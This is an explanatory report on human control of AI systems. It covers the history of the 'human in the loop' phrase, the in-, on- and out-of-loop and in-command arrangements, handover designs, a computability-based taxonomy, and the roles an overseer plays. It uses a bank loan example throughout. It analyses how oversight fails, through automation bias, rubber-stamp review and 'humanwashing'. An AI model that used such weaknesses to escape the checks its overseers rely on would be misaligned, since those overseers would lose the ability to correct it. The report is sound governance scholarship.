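# Human control, human-in-the-loop and society-in-the-loop requirements for AI systems

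## What human control and "the loop" mean

Human control of an AI system is the ability of people to determine or change what the system does, whether through its design, its operation or the rules for its use. Since about 2018, ethics guidelines, laws and scholars have increasingly called for such control, usually by saying that there should be a "human in the loop". American naval engineers used this phrase in the 1950s for a person whose task they wanted to simplify and, if possible, automate. Policymakers now use it for a person who should keep a machine in check, and much of the confusion about what the requirement obliges people to do comes from this change in meaning.

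### One loan, four parties

At a bank that lends to private customers, for example, an applicant fills in a form, and software turns the entries (income, debts, age, past repayments) into a score. A clerk sees the score with a recommendation to lend or refuse, then follows the recommendation, departs from it or asks for more documents. The applicant gets an answer, which completes one decision cycle. A large bank may run through thousands of these cycles in a week.

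The company that built the scoring software is the designer, which EU law calls the "provider". The bank, which uses the software in its own business, is the deployer. The clerk is the overseer if the bank has told her to look for bad scores and lets her act on what she finds. The applicant is the affected person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) remark in *Humanwashing* that hardly anyone describes the people affected by a decision as "in the loop", although they live with the result.

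Each of these parties except the applicant has some control in the broad sense. The designer chooses the data from which the software learns, and the bank's managers set the cut-off or restrict the software to small loans. Human oversight is narrower. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the common understanding of it as supervision of an AI system by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence its operation or effects. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, which proposed giving society as a whole a part in such control, Rahwan (2017) imagines a credit-scoring system that rejects an adult because someone entered the wrong age, an error that a person might notice from the applicant's photograph. A clerk who noticed the error could not correct the decision without the authority to override the score.

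Even a clerk with full powers of oversight cannot catch everything. If the software undervalues applicants from one district, the clerk won't see the pattern in any single file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as one control and safety layer within a larger risk management system, because oversight cannot deal with all risks.

### The person as a component

*Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) tentatively traces the word "loop" to control theory, the branch of engineering that studies systems that measure their own state and keep adjusting it towards a target. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Many military machines of the 1940s and 1950s needed a person to complete this loop. A gunner saw how far the sight was from the target, turned a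 handle, saw the remaining gap and turned the handle again.

Engineers had to include the gunner in their calculations to predict how accurately such a gun would track. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a history of the field from 1940 to 1985, reports that researchers in Britain in 1944 and in the United States in 1947 described tank and aircraft operators with the same kinds of equations they used for the machinery. Some later models predicted an operator's responses with 95% accuracy.

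People are awkward components in a control system because they adapt. In *A Design Philosophy for Man-Machine Control Systems*, written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, Birmingham and Taylor (1954) welcomed this adaptability because an operator will make the best of even a badly designed system. But they also saw that an equation that fits one person in one control loop may be useless for the next person or machine. They had evidence that operators respond more precisely and less variably when the task is simpler, at least over short periods. They therefore recommended designing the mechanical parts so that the human "need act only as a simple amplifier", producing a movement in proportion to the incoming signal while the equipment handles the rest of the mathematics.

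*Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022), the fullest history of the phrase "human in the loop", dates its first appearance in print to this setting, in a Naval Research Laboratory report of 1958. Anderson and Fort searched the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand, so this is only the earliest printed use they found, and they suspect engineers were already saying something like it in the 1940s. On their reading, Birmingham wanted mechanical parts to replace people wherever feasible, but thought that if safety required someone to monitor the machine anyway, that person might as well also do a component's work if he did it more efficiently. In 1963 Joseph Shea, who managed the Apollo programme, listed the companion phrase "man out of the loop" among current catchphrases.

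### The person as a supervisor

Once a computer could do the moment-to-moment steering, the operator no longer had to be part of the fast loop of measuring and correcting, and could direct it from outside. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the theory of this arrangement, called supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied it to underwater vehicles and their manipulators, which a person operates from a distance and which do part of the work by themselves.

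*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, gives a strict and a loose definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators. In the loose sense, the computer need not close any loop, and may only condense a mass of data into a display or translate a general command into detailed actions. Both follow the model of an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff work out the details and send back a summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to get involved.

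The supervisor's work has five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience so as to plan better. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming as the automatic doors begin to close and presses the button to reopen them.

The bank's scoring software fits the loose definition because it condenses a file into a number, but the five steps are divided among several people. Managers plan, the software company and the bank's technical staff instruct, the clerk monitors and intervenes, and whoever reviews the loan book at the end of the year does most of the learning. Sheridan's supervisor had all five functions and could change the plan after a bad week, whereas an overseer in a modern organisation often has only two and depends on someone more senior to read the complaints.

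According to Sheridan and Hennessy, supervisors cannot follow everything that happens in these systems because the systems are complex and partly run themselves. Supervisors may also be unable to weigh every relevant factor, even with all the information available. Sheridan and Hennessy conclude that supervisory control removes manual work but depends on the person's decision-making skill and is vulnerable to errors in those decisions.

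### Eleven meanings

By the early 1990s, machine learning researchers were also using "human in the loop" to mean a person who supplies the examples that software learns from or corrects its attempts. Rahwan counts workers who label training data as a simple form of this, and their labels made possible the benchmarks behind major advances in computer vision. Anyone who marks an email as spam plays the same role, as one of many people the filter learns from. In more specialised work, according to Methnani and colleagues, experts join the learning phase because there are too few data, or the important events are too rare, for the algorithm to learn without them.

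Anderson and Fort made a table of the uses they found, with eleven entries for "human in the loop" alone. The entries are shortened here.

| Publications found | What "human in the loop" meant |
|---|---|
| 1954, 1959, 1976 | A component of a control system, to simplify and replace where possible |
| 1954, 1963 | A monitor of a control system |
| 1979 | A complex component of a calculating system, to replace where possible |
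| 1985 | A hidden component of an automated system |
| 1988 | A simulation in which people act in real time |
| 1993, 1995 | A trainable component of a simulation |
| 1993, 1995 | Anyone involved in any way in using a computerised system |
| 1993 | Someone who trains an algorithm |
| 1998 | Someone whom motion-control algorithms assist (robotics) |
| 2000 | An unavoidable component for which the control system has to compensate |
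| 2019 | Someone able to intervene in every decision cycle of a system |

Only two of the eleven entries, the monitor and the last one, clearly describe a person whose job is to restrain a system. The last comes from the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines also list "human on the loop" and a new term, "human in command", as other ways to arrange oversight.

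Anderson and Fort conclude that this family of terms rests on a contradiction, because engineers regard the person as a component to remove, while ethicists regard the person as an overseer to keep. "Contradiction" seems too strong. Birmingham and Taylor already distinguished monitoring from component work, and a bank can need a clerk's signature to complete a loan and also want her to catch mistakes. But the two roles call for conflicting qualities. A good component is quick, cheap and uniform, and agrees with the rest of the machinery, whereas an overseer is useful when she slows down and disagrees. Someone who simply amplifies whatever the software recommends is close to the ideal operator of 1954, but can't act as a check on a credit score.

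They propose dropping the loop terms for ethical purposes and instead rating people on how far they take part in making a technology, based on how replaceable they are, how much they guide the design, and how long their contribution lasts. A safety driver who can do little more than stop a self-driving car with a red button ranks near the bottom of this scale. The ranking fairly reflects the driver's influence over the product, but the scale does not measure what a regulator would most want to know, which is whether the button works and whether the driver will press it in time.

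### Improving a system and restraining it

For law and policy, the eleven meanings matter less than the underlying distinction between people improving the model and people restraining the system. If the clerk at the bank only marks scores that look wrong to her, and the software company uses her marks to train next year's version, she is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but the applicant in front of her is still refused. If she sets a score aside and grants the loan, she is in the loop in the governance sense.

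Rahwan (2017) distinguished involving humans to make a system more accurate or quicker to learn from involving them to regulate its behaviour. The two are easily confused. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, point out that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for an annotator whom a learning system asks to label difficult examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Wilson and colleagues object that learning loops aren't designed to provide oversight, but the phrase makes them sound reassuring anyway. They advise readers who see the phrase to ask whether the person acts during training or during decisions and, if during decisions, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. They call cases with no evident effect "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

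With AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task by themselves, a single click can put the user in the loop in both senses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a user who must prevent unintended harm, a role with roots in aviation, and authorise consequential actions, as in the debate on autonomous weapons, while the developer may use the same exchanges to train the next model. The two senses can still be told apart by whether the click could have stopped the action at hand or only made similar actions less likely in future. From here on, "human in the loop" has the governance sense.

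Even in that sense, the loop is a loose metaphor. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a control loop, in which information comes in from sensors and instructions go back out to the machinery, from an information loop. People who ask a colleague to keep them in the loop mean the second kind, since they want to know what is happening but do not normally expect to act. A robot arm has a full control loop, but a loan decision mostly lacks one because the answer goes to the applicant and nothing routinely returns to the sources of the data. Wilson and colleagues would therefore stop using the word for decision systems. This is sound advice for anyone describing a particular system, but the term is now hard to remove from guidelines and legal commentary, and readers of either have to work out case by case whether a person controls something or is only informed.

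### How human control became a standard demand

Jessica Fjeld, who led a Harvard comparison of thirty-six sets of AI principles, told the Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 she seemed to hear of a new set every other day. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) reviewed the most prominent sets and found "human oversight, control, auditing" in 12 of them. According to the summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, that was 54% of the 22 documents, compared with 82% for privacy and 77% for accountability. Human control was therefore common, but not among the most common principles. Because Hagendorff's category also included auditing, some of the 12 may have contained little more than a call for audits.

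Whether human control appears as a separate principle depends on how a reviewer sorts the guidelines. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) reviewed 84 guidelines and identified eleven principles. None of them is human control, and the nearest is "freedom and autonomy". By October 2023, *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) had reviewed 200 guidelines and recommendations.

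The guidelines seldom explained how to put their principles into practice. Only one of the 22 documents Hagendorff reviewed had any notes on how to apply its principles technically, and those were few. An organisation could endorse human oversight without deciding who would do it, what information they would have, or what power they would have to say no.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which would make human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. Such a duty must be specific enough for companies to build to and inspectors to check, which is probably the main reason so much of the scholarly work on the subject dates from 2021 to 2023. Researchers also had other reasons. Methnani and colleagues, writing in September 2021, complained that the guidelines' general statements gave no clear criteria for assessing a system, and argued that the mere presence of a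 human does not amount to oversight. Anderson and Fort began their history after working with developers and industrial partners who used "human in the loop" fairly indiscriminately. In 2022 Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, examined policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and attacked their assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

Baum and Laux argue that the growing literature made the loop terms more ambiguous, with computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists each using them in their own way. They propose dropping the spatial metaphor and asking, for any system, what happens to the decision if the person does nothing.

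## Where the person stands: in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop or in command

In its 2019 guidelines, the European Commission's expert group defined three positions for a person who oversees an AI system. A person is *in the loop* if she can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group said is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". She is *on the loop* if she can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. She is *in command* if she can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in a particular situation. Methnani and colleagues take up these positions as possible forms of oversight, while Anderson and Fort criticise them as too general. According to the European Commission, a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess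 their own systems followed in July 2020.

The group did not define *out of the loop*. Methnani and colleagues use the term for a system that carries out its task independently. Their definition of "on the loop" leaves out the design work and covers only a supervisor who watches the system and interrupts when needed. The phrase has that meaning in the rest of this report.

The group's in-the-loop definition covers two arrangements. In both, the bank's clerk can intervene in every cycle while she is at her desk, but they differ when she is off sick. If no loan can go out without her signature, none goes out. If the software's decisions take effect unless she stops them, they all take effect. Baum and Laux build their taxonomy on this difference. They call a person's contribution *constitutive* if the process cannot produce an output without it, and *corrective* if someone outside the normal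 chain of events can prevent, change or override what the chain produces. They count only constitutive contributions as in the loop and place corrective ones, including human oversight, on the loop. Correction can come while the process runs, afterwards or in advance. The overseers in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, for instance, reviewed their system periodically, so a bad output could stand until the next review.

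The bank could run its scoring software in any of the four ways, and each would require different staff and different work from the software company.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | When she can act | What the designer must build | Whom the bank must employ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Every file, with its score | Before each answer goes out | A screen with the grounds for the score and a way to depart from it | Enough clerks for every application |
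| On the loop | A running display of decisions, with alerts | While the software runs | Alerts, a pause button and a way to reverse decisions | A few supervisors, on duty whenever the software runs |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, until a complaint or breakdown | After the event | Fixed limits on what the software may decide, an automatic stop outside them, and records | Staff for complaints and repairs |
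| In command | Totals, audits and complaints | Before purchase, at reviews and after incidents | Reports on effects, and settings to restrict or withdraw the software | Managers with the authority to withdraw it, and people who can lend without it |

The bank's managers can be in command under any of the other three arrangements, and they may well choose one for small loans and another for mortgages.

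### How each arrangement fails

A person in the loop can become a bottleneck, as Methnani and colleagues point out, because every cycle has to wait for that person. Suppose the bank receives 5,000 applications a week and each takes ten minutes to review properly. That is 833 hours of work, enough for about 22 full-time clerks. Five clerks would have only two and a quarter minutes for each file. The bank can hire more clerks, let applicants wait or let the clerks hurry, and letting them hurry costs the least.

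Waiting for a person to act is most dangerous when harm grows by the minute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in Paris. The detection system alerted the monitoring office to a fire but didn't give its exact location. French fire alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts, so a person had to make the call. The employee on duty was unsupervised and on his third day in the job. He sent a guard to check the attic, a six-minute climb, but the guard went up into the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

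People in the loop may also lack the information or the options to do anything useful. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Client advisers could override each classification. But according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

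A supervisor on the loop can oversee far more at once. In Methnani and colleagues' example, one person watches several assembly robots and interrupts only if one fails. But she has to keep track of both the machines and what is happening around them. She also has to trust the machines about as much as they deserve, because she will rarely step in if she trusts them too much and will do so constantly if she trusts them too little. An article in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, describes how operators disengage when a system is usually right, and so are least able to react when it fails.

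In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to Chiodo and colleagues, who draw on the official investigation, the car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring her to do anything. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. For the next 4.1 seconds its classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", because nobody had programmed it to classify a jaywalker. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact but gave its first warning only 0.2 seconds before, which is roughly human reaction time. The driver had been looking down, reportedly at a television programme on her phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The warning came too late for any driver to act on, though an attentive one might have seen the pedestrian without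 it.

Methnani and colleagues accept out-of-the-loop systems for tasks where people are too slow or know too little, such as driver-assistance systems that override the driver when a collision threatens. They argue that people still oversee such a system if its behaviour is explicit and known in advance, because people chose that behaviour. But AI systems can depart from what their designers expected, and the person who then has to step in may not have done the work for years. A bank that automated all its small loans long ago, for example, may have few clerks who can still assess one by hand.

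Managers in command don't have to follow individual files, but they detect faults late. If the software undervalues applicants from one district, managers may notice only in the quarterly figures, after three months of wrong refusals. Anderson and Fort also doubt that the power to switch off a system is much use once an organisation depends on it. A factory with an AI system built deep into its production line cannot shut the system down every time there is a problem.

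The interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to on-the-loop supervision. One, speaking about the energy industry, looked forward to seeing "how we can incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grows. In a defence-surveillance case, national law ruled out this shift, however capable the system, because the law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions.

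### Handing control back and forth

The interviewees describe control passing only from people to the system. In 2021 Methnani and colleagues proposed that people should also be able to take control back when conditions change. Under what they call *variable autonomy*, people can adjust the independence of all or part of a system while it runs, anywhere from full autonomy to complete remote operation. The idea comes from robotics, where it suits exploration over an unreliable connection or an operator managing several robots.

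A designer has to decide which of the system's permissions (what it may do alone), obligations (how many tasks it has) and capabilities (which information and other systems it can reach) can change, and who can change them. In a "human-initiative" design, only the person can make changes, so she needs enough information to know when to do so. In a "mixed-initiative" design, the system can also start the transfer of control, under conditions that someone has programmed. In both designs, the person who receives control must be capable, available and authorised, and the transfer must not cause too much delay or confusion.

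Methnani and colleagues apply this to the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Applicants complained that husbands were getting much higher credit limits than their wives, some of whom had better credit scores. When they appealed, they were told that an algorithm had decided and that they could not challenge it. Under Apple's policy, they had to wait six months to appeal. New York's financial regulator found no unlawful discrimination but criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to customers.

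Methnani and colleagues do not spell out a handover step by step. Under their requirements, one might go like this:

1. The software gives a woman a limit of $1,000 and her husband, on similar finances, $10,000. She appeals, which triggers the handover.
2. The software loses its permission to set her limit, but continues with everyone else's.
3. Her file goes to a named analyst who is on duty, knows how the scoring works and has the authority to change the limit. The analyst sees the data behind the decision and the main reasons for it.
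4. If the analyst has not opened the file within two working days, it passes to a colleague. Methnani and colleagues warn that a person may not respond to a request for input, so the design needs a fallback.
5. The analyst decides on a limit and explains it to the applicant.
6. If the fault could affect other people, the analyst suspends the software's permission for all similar applications. Clerks handle these until engineers have corrected and tested the software, which then gets its permission back.

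Up to step 5 this is an ordinary, decent complaints procedure, and the software's autonomy hardly varies. The sixth step goes further, because one person's complaint changes how the bank treats people who never complained. It still depends on somebody noticing the problem, which these applicants could do by comparing their limits with a spouse's. A single woman with the same low limit would have had little reason to appeal.

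A mixed-initiative design could start the handover without a complaint. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that alerts an official and hands over the case when income records conflict with the claimant's declared income. This works for a conflict that the designers foresaw. But the EDPS warns that a system may register high uncertainty and still continue unless it has an explicit handover mechanism. Some failures do not register as uncertainty. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and a system cannot hand over control in response to a truck it has not detected. A system can likewise produce a score that undervalues women without registering any uncertainty.

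Methnani and colleagues cite evidence from robotics that performance improves when people can take over at the point of error. For credit decisions, they offer a design argument but no measured results, and they leave the best sequence for transferring control to future work. They argue more convincingly against fixed arrangements, since for a mass-market credit card, continuous human supervision takes too much labour and full automation is too risky in uncertain cases.

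### Counting the questions that matter

Chiodo and colleagues sort arrangements by how far a person's answers can change the result. They borrow from computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve in principle. An *oracle machine* is an ordinary computing procedure that can, at certain steps, pass a question to an outside source, the "oracle", and continue with the answer, however the oracle arrived at it. If the procedure is $T$ and the oracle's answers form a function $f$, the combination is written $T^f$. In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the person supplies $f$. A problem *reduces* to $f$ if some machine that can consult $f$ solves it.

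A query to the person is *real* only if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outcomes. The person can also call an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output and does not count as an outcome. A confirmation box is therefore not a real query if "yes" leads to the one result the machine had already computed and "no" stops it. There are three kinds of arrangement, depending on the number of real queries, and Chiodo and colleagues illustrate them with a route planner.

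| Arrangement | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | The route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | A total function: the machine alone fixes an answer for every input | Offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer to it is the output | A many-one reduction | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no limit set in advance | A Turing reduction | Starts from the wish to visit a sibling, asks about times, luggage and companions, and may end by suggesting the train |

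With a given person, an involved interaction can solve the most problems, and Chiodo and colleagues think it also has the greatest potential for safety. They expect it to make the system easier to explain, because a real question has to express part of what the machine is doing in terms a person can understand. A series of real questions breaks the one large black box left by trivial monitoring into smaller ones, with readable questions and answers in between. If the credit software prompted the clerk to say whether an applicant's postcode was relevant, she would at least learn that the postcode was under consideration, although not how much it weighed.

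Chiodo and colleagues argue that responsibility gets harder to assign as the exchange gets longer. A clerk who picks one of three offers has made one identifiable choice. If she instead answers thirty questions, each depending on her earlier answers and influencing her later ones, it may be impossible to tell, even from a complete log, which step caused a bad loan. They call this trade-off between explanation and responsibility unavoidable, but their mathematics can't support that claim because it counts queries and outcomes and measures neither explanation nor responsibility. The trade-off is plausible for long, tangled exchanges, but a well-designed log could reduce it in shorter ones. Even when responsibility is easy to assign to one person, doing so can be unfair. In the Uber case, which they class as trivial monitoring, the employee faced the criminal liability although the failures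 ranged from the software's classification of pedestrians to the company's safety culture.

Each arrangement can fail in different ways. Someone who can only let the machine proceed or stop it is prone to fatigue, automation bias (following a machine's output without enough checking) and a lack of nerve. With endpoint action, the outcome depends on what the person learns at one moment, as in the monitoring office at Notre-Dame. Involved interaction can wear people out, or give them many small decisions that together change very little. One of the researchers, who advised more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, was told several times that such a problem would be human error, so the company was not responsible for it.

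An arrangement can also change from one kind to another while the software stays the same. If a bank approves every application above a certain score and refuses every one below it, the clerk is only applying a rule that the machine could apply itself. Chiodo and colleagues see this change in the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. In their reading, lenders appeared to make the final decision but relied so heavily on the score that endpoint action had become trivial monitoring.

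### Whether the count repairs the labels

Anderson and Fort object to the loop terms partly because people use them inconsistently. In 2011, "on the loop" described someone watching the progress of drone mission planning, but in 2012 it described someone actively guiding such planning. Their table has eight entries for "out of the loop". One from 2008 allows the person to retake control, and one from 2018 includes a driver who has her hands on the wheel but is not watching the road. They do not object to practical use of the terms inside a technical field such as robotics, although they find that use is often inconsistent there too.

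Chiodo and colleagues make progress by asking whether a person's answer can change the outcome, which is a better question than whether she is "in" or "on" the loop. Two inspectors with full access to a system could hope to agree on the answer, though it would take work. It is easy to show that a person is present, but to prove that an arrangement is more than trivial monitoring, an inspector has to rule out that the machine ignores the person's answers or could have produced them itself.

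The labels still conflict in the most common case, where a person must sign off on every decision. Suppose a clerk must review each loan and can only approve or block it. For Baum and Laux, she is in the loop because there is no output without her. Chiodo and colleagues would class her role as trivial monitoring, which they equate with a limited form of on-the-loop supervision. Even their own classification depends on what counts as an output. If blocking a loan just stops the machine, she has no real query to answer. If a refusal is itself an output, as it surely is for the applicant, she does have one, and her role is an endpoint action.

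The second part of the objection is that the terms treat person and system as separate, with the person steering, watching or switching off the system from outside. Anderson and Fort write that people are now in their technology, and it is in them, in ways that this picture leaves out. Chiodo and colleagues have an answer, because they model the whole human–machine arrangement as a machine, and the person is one source of what it computes. She comes in exactly where the developer cannot predict or program the answer, and she may change her mind, be tired or learn from experience, so she is not the predictable component that Birmingham and Taylor wanted in 1954.

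But they also treat her answers as fixed for practical purposes, because the developer has at best a very weak influence on them. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that each query changes how the person sees the process, and so how she might answer. For example, a clerk who has seen a low score reads the rest of the file with that score in mind. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* explains a separate distinction, from Baum and Laux, that covers this. Person and system are *complementary* if each forms a judgement independently, and *hybrid* if the way the system presents the case is part of the person's judgement. We cannot tell which applies from the number of queries alone.

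It also leaves out what people can manage. In theory, twenty fixed yes-or-no questions can be combined into a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ (more than a million) options. A driver could answer the twenty questions but could never use the list, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people "do not operate like abstract oracles".

Anderson and Fort mainly wanted to draw attention back to the people who make a technology. Chiodo and colleagues explicitly exclude human input during training and development, as well as systems that operate without human input. Their scheme therefore leaves out the engineer who chose the credit data and the manager who decides whether the bank should use the score at all.

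## What the person is there to do

The bank's managers may want the clerk in the loop to catch wrong scores, explain refusals or answer for bad loans, or only to save her job. According to Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, policymakers who require a person rarely say why. Without a stated purpose, nobody can design the job properly or judge whether adding the person has helped.

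The three American law professors define a human in the loop as a person involved in one particular decision that an algorithm also helps to make. Their definition includes supervisors whom others would place "on the loop", and even people with no real influence on the result. They chose it because it reflects how lawmakers tend to think, and then explain why it misleads.

The term "human in the loop" leaves out most of the people who influence a system. Engineers set a self-driving truck's tolerance for risk, a transport company orders its drivers to use the software, inspectors suggest changes after crashes, and city officials lay out the streets, but only the driver counts as in the loop. Who counts also depends on how one describes the task. If a modern lift's task is to travel to the requested floor, nobody is in the loop, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger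 is.

A law with too narrow a scope can leave out important people. In 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that the debate on autonomous weapons focus on the functions of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues point out that this focus leaves out people who build or use software that only recommends targets, although its recommendations can also lead to deaths.

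### Nine reasons to want a person

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might play. One person often has several of them, and some are unrelated to accuracy.

The most obvious role is *corrective*. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often didn't check, charged people with fraud if they failed to reply, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. An audit later found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. The reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped, but a 44% error rate still makes them a poor safeguard.

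Correction can also mean adapting a sound general result to one individual. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are possible, and a doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can adjust the estimate. The person may also be there to correct bias. Facial recognition has made more errors with Black women than with white men. This may be one reason Colorado requires state agencies that use it for decisions with legal effects to have trained reviewers with authority to change the result.

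In the *resilience* role, a person limits the damage when a system breaks down, like a pilot who takes over from a failing autopilot.

A person in the *justificatory* role gives reasons for a decision so that the people it affects, such as someone denied parole, can accept or contest it. Crootof and colleagues think this person needs insight into the machine's decision but not the ability to change it. Dooling's argument in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* suggests that the person needs both. American federal agencies must publish reasons for their regulations, and Dooling argues that the officials who owe these reasons may not leave the writing to a machine, even if they edit its draft. People often discover that a decision is wrong when they try to write down the reasons for it, and a writer who discovers this must be able to change the decision. Insight alone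 may be enough for a clerk who explains how a bank applied a fixed rule, but Dooling's argument is stronger for a new regulation, where the reasons ought to determine the outcome.

In the *dignitary* role, the human protects the affected person from being treated as an object. Some people think a decision is more humane simply because a human makes it. Others think the human must do something for the affected person, such as hear her side or reconsider the result, and Crootof and colleagues find this view easier to accept. Dignity might justify keeping judges in criminal sentencing even if software could predict reoffending more accurately, but it matters much less when an automated defence system shoots down missiles.

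In the *accountability* role, a person bears legal or moral responsibility, like a doctor who makes the final diagnosis with the help of software.

A person in the *stand-in* role is there to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this purpose. Dooling describes an apparent example. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, proposed to delete half of all federal regulations with only 7% of the human work this would otherwise take. Lawyers would spend 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule, which Dooling considers absurdly little.

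A person in the *friction* role slows a system down by acting more slowly than a machine would. For example, some websites try to block automated transactions by making visitors tick a box saying "I am not a robot".

The "warm body" role preserves someone's job. The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence", meaning AI that assists doctors rather than replacing them. The role benefits the person in the loop but may harm the people affected by the decisions, such as patients whose doctors make more mistakes than the software would.

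In the *interface* role, a person helps others use the system. A tax adviser, for example, enters a client's figures and explains the result, but may have no influence on it.

Crootof and colleagues say what a person needs for only a few of these roles. For the others, the needs follow from the purpose.

| Role | Information | Authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | The facts of the case and the grounds for the result | To change the result | Enough to examine the case before the result takes effect |
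| Resilience | Instruments that show what has failed | To stop the system or take over | Enough warning to understand the failure |
| Justificatory | The real grounds for the decision | To demand those grounds and, for new rules, to change the decision | Enough to write the reasons before any deadline for appeal |
| Dignitary | The affected person's own account | To reconsider, unless presence alone is enough | Enough to listen |
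| Accountability | Everything a sound decision requires | To make the final decision | Enough to use judgement |
| Stand-in | None | None | None |
| Friction | None | To withhold approval | Enough to cause the intended delay |
| "Warm body" | Whatever the job still involves | Whatever the job still involves | Paid working hours |
| Interface | How the system works and what the user wants | To enter data and pass on results | As long as the user needs |

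### The MABA-MABA trap

Lawmakers who add a person to correct an algorithm often assume that the person will supply whatever the algorithm lacks. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", short for "men are better at, machines are better at". The idea goes back to a 1951 report on air traffic control by Paul Fitts, who listed the strengths of humans and machines in two columns. Machines were better at routine, repetitive tasks, for example, and humans at improvising. Such lists are often accurate, but it is a mistake to expect a person and a machine to each keep their strengths when they work together.

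People are better than software at dealing with strange debris on a road, but giving the driver control only helps if there is time to steer around it. US regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had switched itself off less than one second before impact, which is too late for a driver to respond.

The machine can also change what the person does long before an emergency. In 2017 the captain of the destroyer USS *John McCain* stopped trusting the ship's new, error-prone navigation system and often ran it in a backup manual mode. This was sensible by the logic of the two columns, because a person was taking over from an unreliable machine. But he did not know that manual mode switched off several safeguards and allowed different stations to take over the steering without the sailors noticing. The screen showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither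 of two helmsmen saw it was the wrong one. The ship turned unexpectedly, seemed impossible to steer and hit another vessel, killing ten sailors.

Distrust of a machine has also prevented disasters. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided, against his orders, that a warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm. Twenty minutes later he learned that he was right. But telling overseers to trust their systems less would not solve the problem. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system.

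### Speed against friction

Two roles can also require opposite things of the same person. High-frequency trading programs buy and sell shares in millionths of a second, and Crootof and colleagues suggest that a regulator could slow them down by requiring a person to approve every trade. Suppose a program needs ten millionths of a second to decide on a trade and the approver needs two seconds. She takes 200,000 times as long and can review 1,800 trades an hour. She would work very well as friction even if she knew nothing about shares.

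Suppose the regulator also wants her to catch bad trades. Two seconds may be enough to notice an extra zero, but not to judge whether a trade makes sense given everything else the firm owns. If she takes two minutes, the prices the program used will be long out of date. The firm also loses money while she thinks, so it will prefer approvers who click quickly. Those approvers slow trading somewhat but catch almost no bad trades. The rule could even make errors worse, because any trade that would undo a mistake also has to wait for approval.

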